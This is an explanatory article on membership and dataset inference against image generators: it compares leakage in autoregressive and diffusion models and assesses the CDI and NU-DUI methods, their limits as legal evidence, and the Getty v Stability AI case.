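Kowalczuk and colleagues studied three families of IARs. VAR starts with a coarse version of the picture and adds finer ones, RAR predicts one token at a time, and MAR uses a small diffusion model to produce its tokens. The developers had trained all the models on ImageNet, which has a separate validation set. The researchers could therefore easily run a fair test without fine-tuning, using 10,000 training pictures as members and 10,000 validation pictures as non-members.

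Attacks borrowed from language models identified at most 16.7% of training images at a 1% false positive rate. A new attack improved on this by using ImageNet's category labels. These IARs learn to generate pictures both with a label, such as "wine bottle", and without one. For VAR and RAR, the attack runs the suspect picture through the model both ways and measures how much the correct label raises the probability of each token. The increase tends to be larger for pictures the model was trained on. The attack then applies the existing language-model tests to these differences instead of the raw probabilities.

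The table compares some of the models. The dataset inference column gives the number of suspect pictures needed to detect that a set was in the training data.

| Model | Type | Parameters | TPR at 1% FPR (%) | Pictures for dataset inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d16 | IAR | 310 million | 3.05 | 100 |
| VAR-d30 | IAR | 2.1 billion | 94.57 | 4 |
| RAR-XXL | IAR | 1.5 billion | 49.80 | 8 |
| MAR-H | IAR with diffusion | 942 million | 3.40 | 300 |
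| SiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 675 million | 6.38 | 300 |
| MDTv2-XL/2 | Diffusion | 742 million | 4.91 | 200 |

With 500 members and 500 non-members, the attack on VAR-d30 would correctly flag about 473 members and wrongly flag 5 non-members. These figures are from a correction that Kowalczuk and colleagues made in February 2026. The conference version reported that the attack flagged 86.38% of members for VAR-d30 and that dataset inference needed six pictures. VAR's code had randomly dropped the label from about a tenth of the pictures, which erased their signal.

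They give three reasons for the leak. First, VAR and RAR output probabilities, which an attacker can use directly, while a diffusion model outputs only a prediction of noise. Second, each time an IAR trains on a picture, it makes many predictions about it, while a diffusion model sees one noisy version. Third, each token gives the attacker a partly separate clue, so combining the clues gives stronger evidence.

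The correction weakened the evidence for the second reason. Kowalczuk and colleagues argued that RAR leaks more than VAR because it learns from 256 sequences per picture instead of 10, and cited RAR-L and VAR-d20 as an example. But VAR-d20's corrected figure is 9.26%, up from 5.95% and slightly above RAR-L's 8.66%.

Among the IARs, detection rates also rise closely with parameter count, and the largest IARs are two to three times bigger than the typical diffusion model in the study. But size can't explain all the differences in detection rate. At about a billion parameters, the rate is 25% for VAR-d24 and 26% for RAR-XL, but 3.4% for MAR-H and only about 1.2% for the diffusion model DiMR-G/2R.

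The IARs' higher scores might only reflect a better attack, so the researchers ran the same basic loss attack on every model. It scored between 1.4% and 5.7% on the IARs and about 1% on the diffusion models. IARs still leaked more, but the gap was far smaller than 94.57% against 6.38%, so much of the headline difference depends on the tailored attack. Even the basic attack is slightly weaker on diffusion models than it could be, because it uses a random step and a single draw of noise, which makes their loss especially erratic. Somebody may yet find a much better attack on diffusion models.

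Dataset inference is also simpler on IARs than on diffusion models. Previous methods trained a classifier to decide how much weight each membership signal should get, which used up some of the auditor's pictures. On IARs, the signals are on average higher for members, so Kowalczuk and colleagues put them on a common scale and added them up. With VAR-d30, this change cut the number of pictures needed from 20 to 8, and the stronger attack cut it to 4. An illustrator would probably need more than four drawings, because the suspect and held-out pictures in this test came from the same well-matched dataset.

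### Recovering the pictures themselves

Kowalczuk and colleagues also got some IARs to reproduce their training pictures. They first ran every training picture through the model and picked, from each of ImageNet's thousand categories, the five whose tokens it predicted best. They then gave the model the beginning of each of these 5,000 pictures, 30 tokens for VAR and RAR or 5 for MAR, and let it generate the rest. They counted a picture as memorised if the result was close enough to the original on a standard copy-detection score.

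The researchers recovered 698 pictures from VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H, but none from smaller versions of these models. Five of the pictures came from both VAR-d30 and RAR-XXL. Many had unusual backgrounds, which may have been enough for the model to reproduce one particular photograph.

Kowalczuk and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on diffusion models, in which researchers generated 175 million images to find 50 memorised ones. But those researchers gave the model only a caption or label, whereas this attack starts from the original picture. It mostly shows that a model has memorised a picture the attacker already has, and would rarely help a snooper find unknown ones. (VAR-d30 did reproduce at least one picture, of a wine bottle, from its label alone.)

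That limitation hardly matters for the illustrator, who has the original drawing. A near-perfect copy could also persuade a court more easily than a membership score. Liang and You point out that proving copying requires showing "substantial similarity" between the works, which a yes-or-no membership test can't do. At the chosen settings, the attack didn't reproduce any validation pictures, though it began to do so when the model received a longer opening. But the attack works for very few pictures. The 698 from VAR-d30 are about 0.05% of the training set.

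### Adding noise to the outputs

Kowalczuk and colleagues tried to reduce the leaks by adding random noise to the models' outputs. For VAR and RAR, they added it to the scores that determine each token's probability. This cut the detection rate for RAR-XL from 26% to 4.4%, but made the generated pictures much worse. With VAR-d30, they could protect only 93 of the 698 memorised images without seriously harming the generated pictures.

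MAR was easier to protect, but it had also leaked the least before the defence was applied. A tiny amount of noise in its tokens reduced membership inference to guessing and stopped dataset inference, with a relatively small loss of quality. Kowalczuk and colleagues call the defence a heuristic and suggest looking into differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any one training example can affect a model. Noise in the outputs can't protect a model whose weights are public, since anyone running it can leave the noise out.

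### How far the 2023 result reaches

The poor results on LAION-mi concern Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the attacks available in 2023, so they don't show that a generator's training pictures are undetectable in general. Part of the difference between these results and VAR-d30's may come from how many times each model was trained on each picture. Liang and You count one pass over roughly 600 million pictures for Stable Diffusion v1.5, while VAR-d30 was trained for 350 passes over ImageNet's 1.3 million. By their standards, the IARs are overtrained. But repetition alone doesn't explain VAR-d30's leakage, because the diffusion model SiT-XL/2 was trained for about 1,400 passes over the same pictures and its detection rate was still only 6.38%.

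It is unclear how much the largest IARs leak when they train on web-scale collections. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested one small text-to-image model, VAR-CLIP, and found a rate of 6.11%, twice that of the label-based VAR of the same size. Both models were trained on ImageNet. They could not fairly test Infinity and HART, two IARs trained on much larger collections, because the developers haven't fully disclosed the training data.

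## Can a whole collection be shown to have been used?

Dataset inference can turn a test that barely beats guessing on one drawing into firm evidence about thousands of them. Suppose a drawing the company never used has a 50% chance of scoring above a threshold, and a drawing it trained on has a 53% chance. If the company used none of 100 drawings, about 50 should score above the threshold, give or take 5, so a count of 53 means little. If it used none of 10,000 drawings, about 5,000 should score above it, give or take 50. A count of 5,300 would be six standard deviations too high. If the scores are independent, chance would produce a count that high about once in a billion tries.

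Papernot and two co-authors designed the original version of dataset inference to expose stolen models. It relied on an effect described in *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024). Training pushes the boundaries between a classifier's categories away from the training examples, so those examples tend to lie further from a boundary than new ones do. In 2024, Dziedzic, Papernot and two co-authors extended the method to language models, where it could help writers find out whether a developer had trained on their text.

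### How CDI works

CDI (Copyrighted Data Identification) does the same for owners whose pictures may have been used to train diffusion models. Dubiński and colleagues presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. They designed it for legal proceedings, so a trusted third party, called the arbitrator, runs the test for the owner.

The owner gives the arbitrator the published pictures it suspects were used for training and a set of unpublished pictures of the same kind, such as sketches. The arbitrator then uses the suspect model to take several measurements of each picture, some of which come from four existing membership attacks. The best of these attacks, on the model where it worked best, found only 5.6% of the training pictures at a 1% false positive rate.

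Dubiński and colleagues added three measurements of their own:

- Gradient masking finds the fifth of the compressed picture that most affects the model's error, replaces it with noise, and measures how well the model restores it.
- Multiple loss records the model's error at ten levels of noise instead of one.
- Noise optimisation adjusts the noisy picture to make the model's error as small as possible, then records the remaining error and the size of the adjustment. The error should fall further for members.

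A scoring model combines the measurements into one number per picture, using logistic regression to weight each measurement and add them up. The arbitrator divides the pictures into five parts, fits the weights on four and scores the fifth, and repeats this until every picture has a score from a model that wasn't fitted on it. Welch's t-test then checks whether the suspect pictures score higher on average than the held-out ones. The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the company hadn't used the pictures. CDI gives a positive result if the p-value is below 0.01 and is inconclusive otherwise.

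The new measurements greatly reduced the number of suspect pictures needed for some models, from 20,000 to 2,000 for U-ViT512. The t-test also helped. Given 1,000 pictures, CDI detected 93% of the collections used to train a model called DiT256, while a simpler method that judged each collection by its single highest score detected 10.5%.

### What "70 images" means

According to the paper's abstract, an owner with as few as 70 pictures can establish their use with more than 99% confidence. That figure comes from the easiest of the eight models in the main experiments. The table gives the collection size at which the average p-value over 1,000 random collections fell below 0.01, and the estimated chance that CDI would detect a collection of 100 pictures.

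| Model | Training pictures | Suspect pictures needed | Chance of detection with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM256 | ImageNet, 1.2 million | 6,000 | 8% |
| U-ViT256 | ImageNet, 1.2 million | 3,000 | 16% |
| DiT256 | ImageNet, 1.2 million | 2,000 | 29% |
| U-ViT512 | ImageNet, 1.2 million | 2,000 | 20% |
| DiT512 | ImageNet, 1.2 million | 1,000 | 29% |
| U-ViT256-Uncond | COCO, 83,000 | 300 | 79% |
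| U-ViT256-T2I | COCO, 83,000 | 200 | 92% |
| U-ViT256-T2I-Deep | COCO, 83,000 | 70 | 100% |

The model that needed 70 pictures has only 58 million parameters and was trained on the same 83,000 photographs about 3,000 times. The later paper on IARs by Kowalczuk and colleagues gives about 200 for diffusion models because it compares models trained on ImageNet, and 200 was the fewest pictures any diffusion model in that comparison needed. Both numbers are best cases. An illustrator with 100 drawings would most likely get an inconclusive result on the five ImageNet models in the table, even if the company had used all the drawings.

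Better membership attacks can reduce these numbers. When Dubiński and colleagues added measurements from a newer attack, CLiD, the smallest requirement fell from 70 to 30 and DiT256's fell from 2,000 to 400, though U-ViT512's stayed at 2,000. But they found that the test needs larger collections for models with larger training sets, and they tested no model trained on a web-scale dataset. Stable Diffusion's training set is hundreds of times the size of ImageNet, so a collection large enough for DiT256 may be far too small for Stable Diffusion.

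The owner also needs held-out pictures, normally as many as the suspect ones. CDI can work with fewer if the suspect set is larger. With one held-out picture for every ten suspect pictures, the required suspect set grew from 70 pictures to 300, and DiT512's grew from 1,000 to 5,000.

"More than 99% confidence" means that the test should come out positive for an innocent company less than 1% of the time, provided its assumptions hold. It doesn't mean a 99% chance that the company used the pictures. An owner who tested 100 innocent companies should expect about one positive result.

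### Partial use and false alarms

A company may have used only some of a collection, perhaps because a filter removed the rest. If it used half of the illustrator's drawings, the average difference between the two sets halves, and the illustrator needs roughly four times as many drawings to detect it. Dubiński and colleagues found that, with a large enough suspect set, CDI still worked when more than half of the set was unused, and for some models when more than 80% was. A positive result therefore shows that the company used some of the collection, possibly only a small part.

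To check for false alarms, the researchers ran CDI 1,000 times on each model with two sets of non-members. The p-values averaged between 0.38 and 0.40, far above the 0.01 threshold. This is reassuring, though somewhat below the 0.5 average of a perfectly calibrated test. An average also doesn't show how often a single audit would fall below 0.01 by mistake. More importantly, both sets came from the same test data and differed only by chance, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when an owner's held-out pictures differ slightly in kind from the pictures being checked.

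### Where would the held-out set come from?

Combining many works can turn a weak membership signal into strong evidence, but it does the same for any other small difference between the sets. If an illustrator's published drawings are slightly more polished than the unpublished ones, and polished drawings are slightly easier for the model to predict, the p-value will become tiny as the collection grows, even if the company used none of it.

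CDI's scoring model adds to this risk. It learns its weights by distinguishing the suspect set from the held-out set, so it can use a difference in either direction. If the published drawings were harder for the image model to predict, that would normally suggest they were not in its training data, but the logistic regression could learn to give harder drawings high scores. The version for IARs is less exposed because it adds up the signals in a fixed direction.

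Even a small difference between the held-out set and the set being tested can mislead the test. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) applied dataset inference to blog posts that a language model had not been trained on, using other posts as the held-out set. Because topics and vocabulary varied from post to post, the model predicted one set better than the other, and the test produced a significant rate of false positives. The paper also warns that a dishonest author could choose mismatched held-out text to accuse a developer. CDI's arbitrator could catch a crude attempt at this but would still depend on the owner to supply the pictures.

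Honest owners may not have suitable pictures either. Illustrators often leave drawings unpublished because they are unfinished or not very good. Drawings made after the company trained its model are certain to be non-members, but the illustrator's style and subjects may have changed by then.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* *on Your Data*, go further and argue that such tests can't provide convincing evidence at all. To know how often a test wrongly accuses a company, one would have to know how the company's model would have behaved without the data in question:

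false positive rate = probability that the test is positive, over models trained without the data

An outsider has only one model, doesn't know the rest of its training data, and can't afford to train others. Testing that model on other pictures only shows how one model performs on different pictures, and the model might happen to do unusually well on the suspect ones.

A held-out set could solve this if the owner had chosen at random which pictures to publish, as an illustrator could by tossing a coin for each of 400 finished drawings. But Zhang and colleagues point out that publishing something also changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A language model never trained on the books would still predict a passage about Harry Potter better than the same passage with the name changed to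 Leo Osborne, because it would have learned Harry Potter's name from reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan fiction.

The same could happen with pictures. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, and argued that an accused developer could use this to discredit an auditor before a judge. If the published drawings and the held-out set have equally many lookalikes in the training data, the lookalikes should affect both sides of the comparison equally. But published drawings will often have more, because other people imitate, edit and repost them. This is a serious problem for the creator of a famous cartoon character, but probably a minor one for a library of obscure stock photographs.

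Zhang and colleagues accept three other kinds of evidence. An owner can hide a random string, called a canary, in each publication and later check how well the model predicts it compared with the strings the owner could have chosen instead. If the real canary is among the k best predicted of N equally likely strings, the false positive rate is at most k/N, because the canary's rank is random if the model never saw it. For example, ranking in the top 10 of 1,000 gives a rate of at most 1%. A watermark spread through the data works on a similar principle. The third kind of evidence is getting the model to reproduce a substantial part of the work, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

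Canaries and watermarks give the owner a false positive rate that doesn't depend on finding a matching held-out set. But the owner has to add them before the company collects the data, so they don't help with drawings that have been online for years. Getting the model to reproduce pictures works after collection, but only for the few it has memorised. Dataset inference covers the many cases where the owner added no marks and the model hasn't memorised the pictures, and how convincing it is depends mostly on the held-out set.

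### Making the missing pictures

NU-DUI (Negative Unlabeled Dataset Usage Inference), which Łapacz and colleagues published in June 2026, creates its own non-members by using an image generator to redraw each suspect picture with the same general content and layout but different details. The generator must belong to a different family from the model under suspicion. A diffusion model can denoise another diffusion model's pictures unusually easily, so they would look much like its own training data. Łapacz and colleagues therefore used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, to test IARs, and VAR, an IAR, to test a diffusion model. The estimates became clearly worse when they used a generator from the same family.

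Generated pictures also contain faint artefacts that real ones lack. To put similar artefacts on both sides, NU-DUI passes the suspect pictures through the generator's autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. It then takes the usual membership measurements of both sets and treats the suspect set as a mixture:

p_U(s) = π × p_M(s) + (1 − π) × p_N(s)

p_U, p_M and p_N are the distributions of scores among the suspect pictures, members and non-members, and π is the fraction of the suspect set that the company used. Suppose 20% of the redrawn pictures have very low scores that members almost never get. If only 8% of the portfolio scores that low, then non-members make up about 8/20, or 40%, of the portfolio, and the company used about 60%. Łapacz and colleagues tried four standard programs for making such estimates.

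The method takes little compute. For 1,000 suspect pictures and RAR-XXL, an IAR with 1.5 billion parameters, it took 42.5 minutes on an A100, a graphics processor common in AI research. An earlier method, DUCI, requires shadow models, and training just one of that size would take more than 1,500 hours on the same processor. An auditor would also need the company's training code and data to build a faithful shadow model.

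Its accuracy is less impressive. The next table gives the average error across the four programs, in percentage points, for collections of 1,000 pictures. For example, if the company had used 60% of a portfolio, an estimate of 70% would be off by 10 points.

| Model | Real held-out pictures | Redrawn pictures only | Redrawn pictures and autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAR-XL | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
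| RAR-XXL | 5.9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| VAR-d24 | 10.5 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| VAR-d30 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| DiT-RF-XL (diffusion) | 7.9 | 17.8 | 24.8 |

On the IARs, the redrawn pictures are a fair substitute for real non-members. The best program had an average error of 5.8 points on RAR-XXL, or about 58 drawings in a portfolio of 1,000. But the autoencoder, which Łapacz and colleagues call "the key ingredient", barely changed the average error on the IARs and if anything raised it slightly. They write that it recovers most of the accuracy lost by using synthetic pictures, but their table doesn't support this. The paper's plots do show estimates moving closer to the truth when the company used only a little of the collection, so the autoencoder may improve accuracy there but reduce it elsewhere.

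On the diffusion model, the autoencoder made the estimates clearly worse. The average error was between 22 and 28 percentage points, depending on the program. Always guessing "half" would give an average error of 25 points if the true fractions were spread evenly between zero and one. One program's error reached 52 points at one of the fractions tested. Larger collections didn't reliably reduce the error. As the collection grew from 100 to 2,000 pictures, one program's average error rose from 26.5 to 30.3 points, which suggests a systematic bias rather than too little data.

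Synthetic held-out data has caused similar problems in research on text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested a method that generates held-out text for language models. On collections the size of a typical benchmark, the differences between real and generated text hid the membership signal. The method gave the right answer in 12 of 32 cases and missed nearly all the text the models had been trained on. When the generator had much more of the original text to learn from, real and generated passages became almost indistinguishable in some collections. A single author couldn't provide that much text, though a large publisher perhaps could.

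The NU-DUI experiments also leave out the case that matters most to an accused company, where it used none of the collection. Łapacz and colleagues excluded this case because existing dataset inference already covers it, but that method needs the real held-out set that NU-DUI was designed to replace. Without the autoencoder, their estimates were too high when the true fraction was small, so NU-DUI could quite possibly report some use where there was none. Until somebody tests this, NU-DUI is better suited to estimating how much of a collection a company used, once it has admitted using some, than to proving a disputed accusation.

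### What a court could do with the result

CDI needs at least grey-box access, meaning the arbitrator must be able to give the model a noisy picture at any chosen step and see the noise it predicts. Two of its measurements, gradient masking and noise optimisation, also need the model's weights. Without those two measurements, CDI needed about a third more suspect pictures on average. An ordinary image API offers neither kind of access, so the owner of a collection would usually need the company's cooperation or a court order.

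NU-DUI's estimates only partly match the American fair-use test that Łapacz and colleagues cite, which concerns how much of a work the defendant used. If each drawing in a portfolio is a separate work, a company that trained on 600 of 1,000 drawings used 600 whole works, not 60% of one. The estimate would still indicate the scale of the copying, which could affect damages or the price of a licence.

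CDI and NU-DUI both cite as motivation the dispute between the picture agency Getty Images and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The case shows that proving use may make little difference to the outcome. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (High Court, 2025), Stability accepted that it had used at least some images from Getty's websites and did not contest the use of 17 sample works. Getty still dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It continued to argue that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because the model doesn't store or reproduce the works. Getty won only a narrow part of its trade mark claim, over generated pictures that carried its watermarks.

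A positive result from CDI would have changed none of this. Getty has since asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable for copyright infringement. The law firm Pinsent Masons discusses the appeal in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Getty and Stability disagreed, however, about how much had been used. Stability admitted that one of the LAION collections contained about 12.3 million of Getty's images and videos, but the High Court declined to find how many Stability had used. The judge thought the number was irrelevant to the remaining claims and the evidence was too weak to establish it. She noted that Stability hadn't necessarily trained on every picture in the original collection, because filters might have removed some first. An accurate version of NU-DUI could help here, since it tests the model rather than the list of pictures collected. But the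 judge also said that Getty would have to establish its rights in each work used, and NU-DUI estimates what fraction of a collection was used without identifying the pictures.
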